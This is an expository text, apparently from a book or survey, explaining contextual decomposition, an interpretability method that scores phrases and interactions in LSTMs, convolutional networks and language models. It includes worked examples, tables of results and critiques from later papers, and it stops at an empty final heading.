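$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(f_T \odot \cdots \odot f_{t+1}\big) \odot i_t \odot g_t$$

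Each term in the sum comes from one step, and the method credits the whole term to the word read at that step. Later papers call this *cell decomposition*.

To test the scores, Murdoch and Szlam looked for phrases made of consistently high-scoring words and ranked them. They then classified each review by the highest-ranked phrase it contained. On Yelp reviews, this classifier was 86.5% accurate and the LSTM was 95.3% accurate. On sentences from film reviews, the figures were 76.2% and 87.3%. Some of the classifier's errors came from ignoring context. For instance, it labeled a review positive because it contained "witty dialogue", although the review called the film boring and complained about how it treated that dialogue. The LSTM classified this review correctly.

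Cell decomposition cannot show how the LSTM does this. The gates in each term depend on other words too, but the method gives those words no credit for their effect on the gates.

### The two parts

CD splits the output vector and the cell state after every word:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

The phrase parts $\beta_t$ and $\beta^c_t$ are meant to contain what comes from the phrase alone. The remainders $\gamma_t$ and $\gamma^c_t$ contain everything that involves other words, including their joint effects with the phrase. All four start at zero.

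The classifier multiplies the last output vector by a matrix $W$ to get one logit per class, so the logits also split into two parts, $W\beta_T + W\gamma_T$. $W\beta_T$ is the phrase's score. Murdoch and colleagues point out that it can be read like a logistic regression coefficient, because the model adds it to $W\gamma_T$ before converting the sum to probabilities. With two classes, they subtract one class's score from the other's to get a single number.

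### Dividing an activation function among its inputs

The input gate at word $t$ is

$$i_t = \sigma\big(W_i x_t + V_i \beta_{t-1} + V_i \gamma_{t-1} + b_i\big)$$

The four terms inside the brackets are easy to tell apart, but $\sigma$ of their sum is not the sum of their separate $\sigma$ values. CD therefore needs a rule, written $L_\sigma$ or $L_{\tanh}$, that divides the result among the terms so that the parts add up to the true value.

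One way is to add the terms one at a time and credit each with the change it causes. Cell decomposition does this at its final $\tanh$, taking the words in the order of the sentence. Inside a gate there is no natural order, so CD averages over all the possible orders. For two terms the rule is

$$L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

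Take $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = -2$, so that the function to be divided is $\tanh(1-2) = -0.762$:

| Order | Change due to 1 | Change due to −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 first | 0.762 | −1.523 |
| −2 first | 0.202 | −0.964 |
| Average | 0.482 | −1.244 |

The averages add up to −0.762, as they should. The second piece is outside the range of $\tanh$, which is possible because the pieces are shares of a total, not activations.

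This is the Shapley value again, with the terms as contributors and the output of the activation function as the total. Computing it exactly usually takes a lot of computation, but a gate has at most four terms and so at most 24 orders. Murdoch and colleagues got better results when they allowed only orders that start with the bias, which leaves at most six. The bias then gets $\sigma(b_i)$, the value of the gate when there is no other input, and the other pieces measure how far each remaining term moves the gate from that value. Since $\sigma(0)$ is ½ and not zero, this also assigns that half to the bias.

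### Expanding the products

The next step is to multiply the gates. While the current word is inside the phrase, its piece of the input gate belongs with the piece that comes from the earlier phrase part:

$$P_i = L_\sigma(W_i x_t) + L_\sigma(V_i\beta_{t-1}), \qquad R_i = L_\sigma(V_i\gamma_{t-1}), \qquad B_i = L_\sigma(b_i)$$

Here $P$ stands for phrase, $R$ for remainder and $B$ for bias. The forget gate $f_t$ and the candidate $g_t$ split in the same way, with $L_{\tanh}$ for the candidate. The new content $i_t \odot g_t$ is then a product of two sums of three pieces each, and multiplying it out gives nine terms. CD assigns them as follows:

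| | Phrase piece of $g_t$ | Remainder piece of $g_t$ | Bias piece of $g_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phrase piece of $i_t$** | phrase part | remainder | phrase part |
| **Remainder piece of $i_t$** | remainder | remainder | remainder |
| **Bias piece of $i_t$** | phrase part | remainder | remainder |

A term goes to the phrase part if it contains a phrase piece and no remainder piece. Terms that mix the phrase with its context go to the remainder, as does the product of the two biases, which involves no word of the phrase.

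The old memory $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$ follows the same rule, with $\beta^c_{t-1}$ as a phrase piece and $\gamma^c_{t-1}$ as a remainder piece. Adding the old memory and the new content gives the full update of the cell state:

$$\beta^c_t = (P_f + B_f)\odot\beta^c_{t-1} + P_i\odot P_g + P_i\odot B_g + B_i\odot P_g$$

$$\gamma^c_t = R_f\odot\beta^c_{t-1} + f_t\odot\gamma^c_{t-1} + R_i\odot g_t + i_t\odot R_g - R_i\odot R_g + B_i\odot B_g$$

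The subtraction in the second equation is there because the two terms before it both include $R_i \odot R_g$. Together the two equations add up to $c_t$. CD then divides the final $\tanh$ between the two parts and multiplies each by the output gate:

$$\beta_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\beta^c_t), \qquad \gamma_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\gamma^c_t)$$

The output gate could be split like the forget gate, but Murdoch and colleagues found that this didn't improve the results and left it whole.

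When the current word is outside the phrase, the only change is that the pieces that come from $x_t$ move from $P$ to $R$. Before the phrase begins, the phrase part is zero and everything is remainder. After the phrase ends, the phrase part continues to change. Suppose the phrase has put 1 into some entry of the cell state. The forget gate would be 0.5 from its bias alone, but a later word lowers it to 0.1, so the cell keeps 0.1. CD records this as 0.5 in the phrase part and −0.4 in the remainder, so it still credits the phrase with 0.5 even though the later word has erased most of what the phrase stored.

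Murdoch and colleagues define a phrase as a run of adjacent words, but the equations require only specifying, at each step, whether the phrase includes the current word. *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up* (Saphra and Lopez, 2020) therefore uses CD for any set of words.

The assignment of mixed terms is a choice, and *Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) revised it for language models.

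### How an interaction score arises

To find the interaction between two parts of a phrase, CD scores the whole phrase and subtracts the scores of the two parts. This takes three runs, one for the whole phrase and one for each part.

An LSTM reads "not good", and one entry of its cell state behaves as follows. After "not" the entry is −0.2, all of it due to that word. At "good" the forget gate is 0.5, all from its bias. The candidate is 0.8, all from "good". The input gate would be 0.5 from its bias, but "not" lowers it by 0.4, to 0.1. The new value of the entry is

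$$0.5 \times (-0.2) + (0.5 - 0.4) \times 0.8 = -0.1 + 0.4 - 0.32 = -0.02$$

The term −0.32 is the product of the piece of the input gate due to "not" and the candidate due to "good". If the chosen phrase is "good", this term mixes phrase and context, so it goes to the remainder and "good" scores 0.4. If the phrase is "not", the term again goes to the remainder, and "not" scores −0.1. Only when the phrase is "not good" does the term belong to the phrase part:

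| Method | "not" | "good" | "not good" | Whole minus parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD | −0.10 | 0.40 | −0.02 | −0.32 |
| Cell decomposition | −0.10 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0 |

These figures leave out the final $\tanh$ and the output gate. Including the $\tanh$ would change the interaction from −0.32 to about −0.30.

Cell decomposition gives "good" only 0.08, because the word's score includes the effect of "not" on the gate. A phrase's score in this method is the sum of its word scores, so the last column is always zero. In CD, "good" stays positive and the negation appears as a separate negative number. That number also agrees with the two-feature test. The entry is −0.02 with both words, −0.1 with "not" alone, 0.4 with "good" alone and 0 with neither, so the difference of differences is −0.32.

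The agreement depends on the product of the gates. The AND unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, contains an interaction but no product. Applying CD's original rule for activation functions to it, with the bias first, gives each feature ½ and the pair 1, so the interaction score is $1 - ½ - ½ = 0$. The two-feature test gives 1. Averaging over orders divides the joint effect equally between the two features, as the Shapley value always does, which leaves nothing for the interaction. CD's interaction score is therefore zero for any activation function applied to a bias and two inputs.

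An LSTM avoids this problem because many of its interactions go through gates. Murdoch and colleagues describe gating as the main idea behind the method. Once the gates are written as sums, the cross-terms in their products show which sources acted together. Feed-forward and convolutional networks have no gates, so applying CD to them takes more than reusing the formulas. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) describes later rules for convolutions and ReLUs. These rules do not average over orders.

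### Context in the phrase part

Murdoch and colleagues describe the phrase part as the contribution made solely by the phrase. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* that this is not strictly true, because the rule for activation functions uses the remainder to compute the phrase part. In the example with $\tanh$, the input 1 gets 0.482 when the other input is −2, but it would get 0.762 if the other input were 0. The same phrase can therefore get different scores in different sentences even if the activations it produces are identical.

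Context also affects the phrase part through the output gate, which depends on every word read so far. CD multiplies the phrase part by the whole gate. A word outside the phrase that lowers the gate from 0.8 to 0.2 would cut an entry of the phrase part to a quarter of its size, but it couldn't change the entry's sign, because a gate is never negative.

None of this affects the sum of the two parts, which Saphra and Lopez checked on their own LSTM, finding an average error below 0.001% at the logits. As they note, the uncertainty is in how CD divides the credit between the phrase and its interactions with other words. CD can therefore assign an effect to the wrong part even when the sum is exact.

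### Comparing word scores with a linear model

Murdoch and colleagues tested CD on two LSTMs trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones, one on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and the other on Yelp reviews. SST contains sentences of 2 to 52 words from film reviews, and people have labelled the sentiment of individual phrases as well as whole sentences. The SST model was 87.2% accurate and the Yelp model 95.4%. The Yelp training data contained 560,000 reviews, but to save computing time, Murdoch and colleagues tested explanations only on a random selection of reviews with at most 40 words. CD is fairly slow because it needs a separate pass through the sentence for each word or phrase it scores.

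The 2018 paper compares CD with cell decomposition, Integrated Gradients, a gradient method and leave one out. The gradient method multiplies the derivative of the output with respect to each word's vector by that vector. Leave one out replaces a word's vector with zeros and measures the change in the output.

The first test concerned single words. A logistic regression that ignores word order gives each word one coefficient, and people generally regard these coefficients as easy to interpret. Murdoch and colleagues reasoned that a good explanation of the LSTM should give words similar scores, so they computed the correlation between the two:

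| Method | SST | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.758 | 0.520 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 |
| Leave one out | 0.510 | 0.358 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 |
| Gradient | 0.375 | 0.336 |

CD came first on SST, slightly ahead of Integrated Gradients, and second on Yelp, behind cell decomposition. Integrated Gradients needed a lot of adjustment to do this well. After consulting its inventors, Murdoch and colleagues used a row of full stops as the baseline and rescaled the scores within each review. They also excluded about 6% of the Yelp reviews because of numerical problems.

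Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, consider this kind of test inadequate. An LSTM can use word order and context, which the linear model ignores. An accurate explanation of the LSTM should therefore differ from the linear coefficients wherever the LSTM does something more complicated, but the test would count that difference as an error.

Jin and colleagues trained their own LSTMs and repeated the test with an additional method, Direct Feed, which gives the network only the word or phrase, without the rest of the sentence, and uses the output as the score. On SST, Direct Feed's word scores had a correlation of 0.680 with the linear coefficients, compared with 0.623 for CD. Its phrase scores had a correlation of 0.559 with the human sentiment ratings, compared with 0.473 for CD. Direct Feed also did better on Yelp, although CD did better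 on a different task, finding relations between people and organisations in text. Because Direct Feed doesn't use the rest of the sentence, it cannot explain what a word did there. If it can still do better than CD, the test mainly rewards scores that reflect a word's usual sentiment.

### Phrases that disagree with their surroundings

The next experiments examined positive phrases in negative text and the reverse. In one Yelp review, the phrase "used to be my favorite" is negative, but "favorite" alone is strongly positive, with a linear coefficient in the 93rd percentile. The other four methods scored "favorite" as neutral or strongly negative. CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Results for "not worth the time" were similar.

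To see whether this was typical, Murdoch and colleagues searched the Yelp data for strongly positive or negative phrases of up to five words that contained a shorter phrase with the opposite sentiment. They used a logistic regression on short word sequences to decide which phrases qualified. Each of the other methods gave the positive and negative shorter phrases almost the same distribution of scores, while CD gave them clearly separate distributions.

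They did the same for longer passages in SST, looking for sentences that contained a phrase one third to two thirds as long as the sentence, with the opposite human label. One such review begins by praising an actress and ends by complaining about her choices, and only CD scored the first part as positive. Integrated Gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases.

They measured the separation with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This is the most by which the share of negative phrases scoring below a cutoff exceeds the share of positive phrases scoring below it, over all possible cutoffs. It is 1 if every negative phrase scores below every positive one, and 0 if the share of negative phrases is not larger at any cutoff.

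| Method | Separation of positive and negative phrases |
|---|---|
| CD | 0.74 |
| Gradient | 0.61 |
| Leave one out | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.33 |
| Cell decomposition | 0 |

Cell decomposition got zero because it scored the negative phrases higher than the positive ones. The gradient method came last in the word test and second in the phrase test, while Integrated Gradients did well on words and badly on phrases. CD's advantage is that it did well in both tests.

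But a method can get a low result here and still describe the LSTM accurately. Leave one out measures the effect of removing a word from a particular sentence. Removing "interesting" from "not interesting" can make the sentence less negative, as Jin and colleagues note, and then a negative score for "interesting" is correct. In the invented example above, removing "good" would lower the cell entry from −0.02 to −0.10, so leave one out would score "good" at 0.08, compared with 0.40 for CD. Both scores are correct for this network, but only CD's matches the usual meaning of "good".

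Testing against human labels favours the kind of score CD gives. Arras and colleagues object that such labels, like a linear model's scores for short phrases, ignore the rest of the sentence. The experiments show that CD recovers the sentiment people see in a phrase. The further conclusion that the LSTM itself treats "my favorite" as positive before reversing it depends on assuming that CD divides the credit correctly.

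### Negation

The test closest to CD's purpose used interaction scores. Murdoch and colleagues searched the SST training data for phrases of fewer than ten words that begin with a negation, identified from a list of eleven words including "not", "never" and "lacks", and continue with something positive or negative. The whole phrase is positive in a *positive negation*, such as "isn't a bad film", and negative in a *negative negation*, such as "isn't very interesting". The interaction score was the CD score of the whole phrase minus the scores of the negation and the negated part.

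The scores of positive and negative negations were clearly separate. Both groups lay near the ends of the distribution of all interaction scores for phrases of fewer than five words, so negations were among the strongest interactions CD found. Of the other methods, only leave one out could produce interaction scores, because the rest add up word scores. Its scores for the two kinds of negation overlapped around zero, which Murdoch and colleagues took to mean that it missed many negations.

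They concluded that the LSTM had learned a mechanism for negation. This test is harder to pass than the earlier ones, because a method that gives each word a fixed sentiment would always produce an interaction of zero. However, Direct Feed could in principle pass it by running the network on "not bad", "not" and "bad" separately. That would show that the network can handle negation in a short phrase, but not that it did so when the phrase appeared in a longer review. The comparison with leave one out therefore does not show how much CD's splitting of the activations adds over running the network on pieces of text.

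CD can also produce a vector for a phrase or an interaction, because $\beta_T$ is a vector, which the classifier then turns into a score. Murdoch and colleagues averaged these vectors over all occurrences in the SST training and validation data and looked for the nearest neighbours. The interaction in "not bad" was close to those in "never dull" and "never fails", while the one in "not entertaining" was close to those in "not funny" and "not engaging". They presented this only as an illustration, but it suggests that the LSTM represents different negations in similar ways, at least as CD divides its activations.

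### Comparing the scores with the network

Singh and colleagues distinguish between *predictive accuracy*, how well a model captures the data, and *descriptive accuracy*, how well an explanation captures what the model has learned. The sentiment tests measure descriptive accuracy only indirectly, since human labels and linear models both come from outside the LSTM. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) notes that descriptive accuracy is generally very hard to measure. In the doctoral dissertation *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing* (2019), Murdoch calls validation a recurring challenge and says each new method required a new way of evaluating it. As a partial solution, Murdoch recommends simulating data with built-in interactions, as Tsang and colleagues did for NID. If a network predicts such data almost perfectly, it has probably learned at least some of the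 interactions, and an explanation can be checked against them.

Arras and colleagues ran a simple test of this kind, though for single inputs. They trained LSTMs with one hidden unit to read a sequence of numbers and either add two of them or subtract the later one from the earlier one. Each step had two input slots, one for the two relevant numbers and one for the rest. They trained 50 networks for each task and explained their outputs on 2,500 new sequences. The correlation between each relevant number and its score should be 1, except for the subtracted number, where it should be −1.

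| Method | Addition: first, second | Subtraction: first, second |
|---|---|---|
| CD | 1.00, 1.00 | −0.26, −0.50 |
| Leave one out | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, −0.69 |
| Gradient | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, −0.99 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, −0.99 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. The version in the table, which Arras and others had developed earlier, gives all the credit for a product to the candidate and none to the gate. CD was essentially perfect on addition but unreliable on subtraction, and its results varied widely between networks. On average, the two relevant numbers received only about half of the total size of its scores.

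Unlike addition, subtraction depends on order, so the LSTM has to use its gates to keep track of which number came first. Arras and colleagues suggest that the gates were saturated, meaning so close to 0 or 1 that further input hardly changed them, and that CD divides saturated gates into pieces inaccurately. The definition of the task may also explain part of the result. The second number is subtracted only because another came before it, which is arguably a joint effect that CD would put in the remainder. But this doesn't explain why the scores for the first number correlated negatively with its value, even though the network added that number to the result.

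CD did better on a real sentiment classifier. Arras and colleagues used an existing LSTM that sorts SST sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive, and deleted up to three words from each test sentence of ten words or more. If a method's word scores are right, deleting the words that most support the correct class should cause many errors. They scaled the loss of accuracy so that 0 matches deleting random words and 100 matches deleting words chosen by how much their removal changes the predicted probability. CD reached 92, layer-wise relevance propagation 97 and the gradient method 66.

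Arras and colleagues also took misclassified sentences and deleted the words that each method scored as most opposed to the correct class, to see how many predictions this corrected. CD reached 36 and layer-wise relevance propagation 49. Deleting words tests the LSTM's own behaviour, so it gives better evidence about the network than the correlations with a linear model. The results support CD's scores for single words, but Arras and colleagues did not test its interaction scores.

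## Contextual decomposition in convolutional networks and language models (2018 to 2020)

Image classifiers consist mainly of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling layers, and CD needs a separate rule for each to split a value into a phrase part and a remainder. *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction* (Godin, Demuynck and colleagues, 2018) gives such rules for small networks that read words letter by letter, and *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) gives them for deep image classifiers.

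### One rule per layer

Singh and colleagues treat a network as a chain of layers. Each layer receives a phrase part β and a remainder γ that add up to its ordinary input, and it must produce a new β and γ that add up to its ordinary output. After the last layer, β is the phrase's score. In an image, the "phrase" is a patch of pixels.

In convolutional and fully connected layers, the weighted sums split easily, because $W(\beta+\gamma) = W\beta + W\gamma$. The bias belongs to neither part, so the rule divides it in proportion to the size of the two sums at each unit:

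$$\beta' = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\,b, \qquad \gamma' = W\gamma + \frac{|W\gamma|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\,b$$

For example, if the patch contributes 3 to a unit and the rest of the image contributes −1, the patch's part gets three quarters of the bias.

At a ReLU, the phrase part is what the unit would output if it received only β, and the remainder is the rest of the real output:

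$$\beta' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta), \qquad \gamma' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta+\gamma) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta)$$

For max-pooling, CD finds the position that had the largest value when the network processed the whole image and copies that position's β and γ. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random units, applies to both parts in the same way. Computing one score takes about as long as running the network once.

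Before adopting these rules, Singh and colleagues extended the LSTM version directly, which produced a method similar to that of Godin and colleagues. That method treats the bias as a separate third term. At a ReLU, it averages over all orders of the three terms to divide the output among the phrase, the rest of the input and the bias, then adds the bias's share to the remainder.

Godin and colleagues used networks with a single convolutional layer, and their rules passed a simple check. They added an artificial character to the start of some Spanish words and trained a network to tell singular words from plural ones. When every singular word and no plural word had this character, CD always gave it the highest score in the singular words. CD attributed the prediction to other characters when the artificial one was equally common in both groups. On unaltered words, the scores often matched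 what linguists would expect. In "económicas", for instance, the "a" contributed most to the label "feminine" and the "s" to "plural".

The direct extension did poorly on VGG-16, a deep network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, so Singh and colleagues made two changes. Sharing the bias between the two parts made the heat maps less noisy, and the new ReLU rule stopped scores from becoming extremely large in regions of the image that should not matter. The new rule probably helps because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta)$ sets a negative phrase part to zero, as the network does with its ordinary activations, whereas averaging passes some of it to the next layer. The evidence for both changes is a visual comparison of heat maps for a few photographs. Neither change made much difference on the study's smaller networks for film reviews and handwritten digits.

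### Two ways to split a ReLU

Suppose a ReLU receives 2 from the phrase and −3 from everything else, so its output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2-3) = 0$. Singh and colleagues' rule assigns 2 to the phrase and −2 to the rest. Averaging over the two orders in which the parts can be added, as Murdoch and colleagues did for LSTMs, gives 1 and −1. Both pairs sum to the output, as required, so the choice between them is a convention.

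The two conventions also lead to different interaction scores:

| Rule | Score of 2 | Score of −3 | Both together | Whole minus parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over orders | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Singh and colleagues | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

With zero as the baseline, the two-feature test gives $0 - 2 - 0 + 0 = -2$, so the newer rule detects an interaction that averaging misses.

The agreement arises because, without biases or max-pooling, each layer computes β exactly as if the rest of the image were zero. A patch's score is then the network's output for that patch alone, and CD's interaction score is the same as the two-feature test. Singh and colleagues call running the network on the patch alone *build-up*, and find that its results are similar to CD's in early layers of VGG-16 but diverge in later ones. Biases and max-pooling must account for the difference, since the other rules are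 identical. CD for convolutional networks therefore has an implicit baseline of zero and is much closer than CD for LSTMs to running the network on part of the input.

### The AND unit

Biases matter for interactions because they often act as thresholds. In the AND unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, the bias of $-1$ sets a threshold that neither feature can pass alone. The following calculation is not from any of the papers, but it uses only the rules above.

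For the input (1,1), the unit outputs 1. When the phrase is the first feature alone, each feature contributes 1 to the sum, so each part gets half of the bias of $-1$. The phrase part is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The second feature alone also scores 0.5. When the phrase is both features, it gets the whole bias and scores $2 - 1 = 1$. CD's interaction score is therefore $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, while the two-feature test gives 1.

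| Method | Each feature alone | Both together | Whole minus parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the unit with absent features at 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Original CD, bias first | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Godin and colleagues | ⅚ | 1½ | −⅙ |
| Singh and colleagues | ½ | 1 | 0 |

None of the three versions of CD detects the interaction, and one gives it the wrong sign. In the version by Singh and colleagues, the error comes from splitting the bias between the features. Each feature then has to exceed only half of the threshold, so each appears to pass it alone.

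The same thing happens in any ReLU unit with two inputs that push it in the same direction. If they contribute $a$ and $b$, with the same sign, the first feature's phrase part before the ReLU is

$$a + \frac{a}{a+b}\,c = \frac{a}{a+b}\,(a+b+c)$$

where $c$ is the bias. This is a fixed fraction of the unit's total input, and the second feature has the other fraction. The two scores therefore always add up to the output, and the interaction score is zero whatever the bias is.

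Max-pooling also produces a CD interaction score of zero. If a pooling layer takes the larger of 3 and 2, the first input scores 3, the second scores 0 and the pair scores 3, so the interaction score is $3 - 3 - 0 = 0$. The two-feature test instead gives $3 - 3 - 2 + 0 = -2$.

CD can also report an interaction where there is none. The function $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 + 1$ is additive, so its features do not interact. At the input (1,1,1), the first feature contributes 1 and the other two cancel, so the first feature gets the whole bias and scores 2. The second feature contributes −1 against 2 from the others, so it gets a third of the bias and scores −⅔. Together, these two features contribute zero and get none of the bias, so the pair scores 0. Subtracting the two individual scores from the pair's score gives an interaction score of $0 - 2 + ⅔ = -1⅓$.

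These examples are single layers. In a deep network, later layers combine activations with both positive and negative weights, so features that pushed a unit in the same direction early on can oppose each other later and produce a non-zero score. The examples do not show how large the errors are in a trained network, but they do show that a network may combine two features even when CD's interaction score is zero, and that a large score does not prove it combines them.

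### Agglomerative contextual decomposition

An image has too many groups of pixels to score them all, so Singh and colleagues added a search procedure called *agglomerative contextual decomposition* (ACD). It builds larger groups from smaller ones and shows the result as a tree.

ACD first scores every feature separately and puts the features in a queue, with the highest scores at the front. It then repeats the following steps:

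1. It takes the group at the front of the queue, along with any others whose priority is close to it, and adds them to the tree.
2. It extends each of these groups by one neighbouring word or pixel, in every possible way.
3. It puts the extended groups in the queue. The priority of each is its own CD score minus the score of the group it extends.

For text, ACD stops when the tree contains the whole sentence. For images, it runs for a set number of rounds and then merges the remaining groups one at a time. On ImageNet, Singh and colleagues started from blocks of pixels instead of single pixels to save time.

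They call the priority an interaction score, but it differs from the score that Murdoch and colleagues used for negation. It subtracts only the old group's score, not the added feature's. If the group and the feature have purely additive effects, the priority is the added feature's own score. The pair has the same priority, $1 - ½ = ½$, for the AND unit and for the average of two features. A feature can therefore be high in the tree because it interacts with its neighbours, or only because it is important.

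The trees can still help locate a mistake. In one review, an LSTM correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a later phrase, about failing to lift the film out of the ordinary, as negative. The error appeared only where ACD joined the two phrases, because the LSTM scored the combination as positive. In a photograph of a hockey player, ACD found separate patches on the puck and on the player's skates that both supported the label "puck". That label scored clearly above the alternatives only after the two patches merged. Singh and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to use skates as evidence for pucks.

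They tested ACD on eleven graduate students at their own university who had all taken a machine learning course. The students saw explanations of two networks, the original and a copy with some of its weights shuffled, and had to say which was more accurate. Shuffling lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8% on film reviews, from 97.7% to 79.6% on handwritten digits and from 42.8% to 32.3% on ImageNet. To prevent students from choosing the network that got an example right, each question showed one example that only the original classified correctly and one that only the copy did.

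Each student answered three questions for every combination of dataset and method, giving 33 answers per combination. On film reviews, only ACD and CD did better than guessing, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. On digits, all methods did about equally well. On ImageNet, only ACD did better than guessing, but its lead over the other methods was not significant either (p-values between 0.07 and 0.15). So the experiment gives some support to CD scores for text, but little evidence that the tree adds anything to them.

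The students also ranked the methods by how much each made them trust the network. ACD ranked clearly highest on film reviews and ImageNet, with an average of 3.5 on ImageNet, where 4 was the best rank. The better network had predicted all of these examples correctly, so trust was appropriate. The test doesn't show whether ACD would also have made students trust a network that deserved less trust.

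A final test used adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Singh and colleagues ranked the pixels of handwritten digits by the order in which they joined the tree, then compared the rankings before and after the alteration. Across five kinds of attack, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.59 to 0.76. For trees built from occlusion scores, which measure how much the output falls when a group of pixels is blanked out, the average correlation was 0.13 to 0.26.

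They took this to mean that ACD captures fundamental aspects of the image and ignores noise. But the noise changed the network's prediction, so an explanation that stays much the same may have missed the cause of the change. A score like CD's, which depends mainly on the patch itself, can also stay stable more easily than an occlusion score, which depends on the rest of the image.

### Choosing which cross-terms count

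In language models, CD remained a method for LSTMs, and the main question was which products of gate pieces belong to the phrase. In "The boys near the car greet", for example, a language model has to predict the plural verb "greet" because of "boys". Only the subject determines the form of the verb, but the words in between determine when the model has to produce that form. The original CD puts every product of the subject with later words into the remainder, and so discards part of the subject's contribution.

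Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, let the analyst decide which products to include. They call this *Generalised Contextual Decomposition* (GCD). Their standard choice for a phrase makes two changes to the original. A product counts towards the phrase if its content comes from the phrase and its gate value comes from the context, though not the other way round. The product of two biases also counts while the model is reading a word of the phrase. Two more choices isolate the biases:

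- One assigns every word to the remainder and keeps only what comes from the gate biases and the model's starting state.
- The other keeps the phrase but leaves out all its products with biases.

The first change alters what an interaction score means. In the earlier "not good" example, "not" lowered the input gate for "good", which produced a term of −0.32. GCD's standard choice assigns this term to "good", because "good" supplied the content. The scores are then 0.08 for "good", −0.10 for "not" and −0.02 for the phrase, so the interaction is zero. Cell decomposition gives the same numbers. This choice is suitable for finding which word a prediction depends on, but it hides the negation that CD was designed to reveal.

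Jumelet and colleagues applied GCD to a two-layer LSTM trained on Wikipedia. They gave it sentences with a second noun between subject and verb, and checked which form of the verb had the higher score. The table gives the percentage of correct choices:

| Subject, second noun | Whole model | Subject only | Biases and starting state only | Subject without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
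| Singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| Plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

The biases and starting state favour the singular almost regardless of the sentence. Jumelet and colleagues call this default reasoning, meaning that the model predicts a singular verb unless a plural subject provides evidence against it. They checked whether the singular was more common in the training text, but the plural forms of these verbs occurred over five times as often.

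They found a similar default for pronouns. In sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because he/she", the biases and starting state favoured "he" in every case. The whole model used the nouns correctly when their gender was explicit, choosing "he" in 100% of sentences with two male nouns and 1.2% of those with two female ones. When the nouns were occupations that are only stereotypically gendered, it chose "he" in 100% of sentences with male stereotypes and still in 84.6% of those with female ones, such as "nurse" and "housekeeper". This default did match the training text, where "he" was nearly four times as common as "she".

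The apparent strength of the default depends on how GCD divides the activation functions. Jumelet and colleagues averaged over all orders because they thought that always putting the bias first gave it too much credit. They noticed the effect of this choice only after reviewers had seen the paper. With the bias first, the subject without biases produced the correct verb in 14.8% of the sentences with two singular nouns, compared with 72.7% in the table. Without the biases, a singular subject therefore seems to contribute almost nothing when the bias goes first, but quite a lot when the orders are averaged. The biases and starting state favoured the singular under both rules, so that finding is more secure.

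### Interdependence between words

CD's interaction score for a classifier is a single number. Saphra and Lopez wanted to measure how strongly two words combine anywhere in an LSTM's output vector, so they used the length of the difference between vectors. If $h_A$ is the phrase part for one set of words, $h_B$ for another and $h_{A\cup B}$ for both, the *decompositional interdependence* is

$$DI(A,B) = \frac{\lVert h_{A\cup B} - (h_A + h_B)\rVert}{\lVert h_{A\cup B}\rVert}$$

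Interdependence is zero if the two phrase parts simply add up. Dividing the interaction by the total makes sentences with large and small activations comparable, but it also inflates the measure when two words nearly cancel. In the "not good" example, the single cell entry has an interaction of −0.32 and a total of −0.02, which would give an interdependence of 16.

Saphra and Lopez trained a one-layer LSTM on Wikipedia text and applied the measure to English sentences with known grammatical structure. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is one grammatical link away from "questions" and two from "asked". Interdependence was higher for words that were closer together. Among pairs the same distance apart, it generally fell as the number of grammatical links between the words grew. This is evidence that the LSTM combines words roughly according to grammatical structure, even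 though it reads them from left to right.

Saphra and Lopez then studied how an LSTM learns long-range patterns, such as "either" predicting a later "or". They used artificial text in which an opening symbol always led to a closing symbol after a fixed number of other symbols. When the sequences in between were also common elsewhere in the text, the network learned sooner to predict the closing symbol, but failed when tested on new sequences. Interdependence between the opening symbol and the sequence was higher in these networks and rose during training. Saphra and Lopez concluded that the LSTM had built the long pattern from shorter ones it had already learned.

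Saphra and Lopez note that errors in how CD divides credit between a phrase and its interactions matter especially for this measure. Interdependence is what remains after subtracting two phrase parts from a third, so any credit that CD gives to a single word instead of the interaction directly changes the result. Comparisons between groups of word pairs are safer than the value for any one pair, if the misallocation is similar across the groups.

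### Training against CD scores

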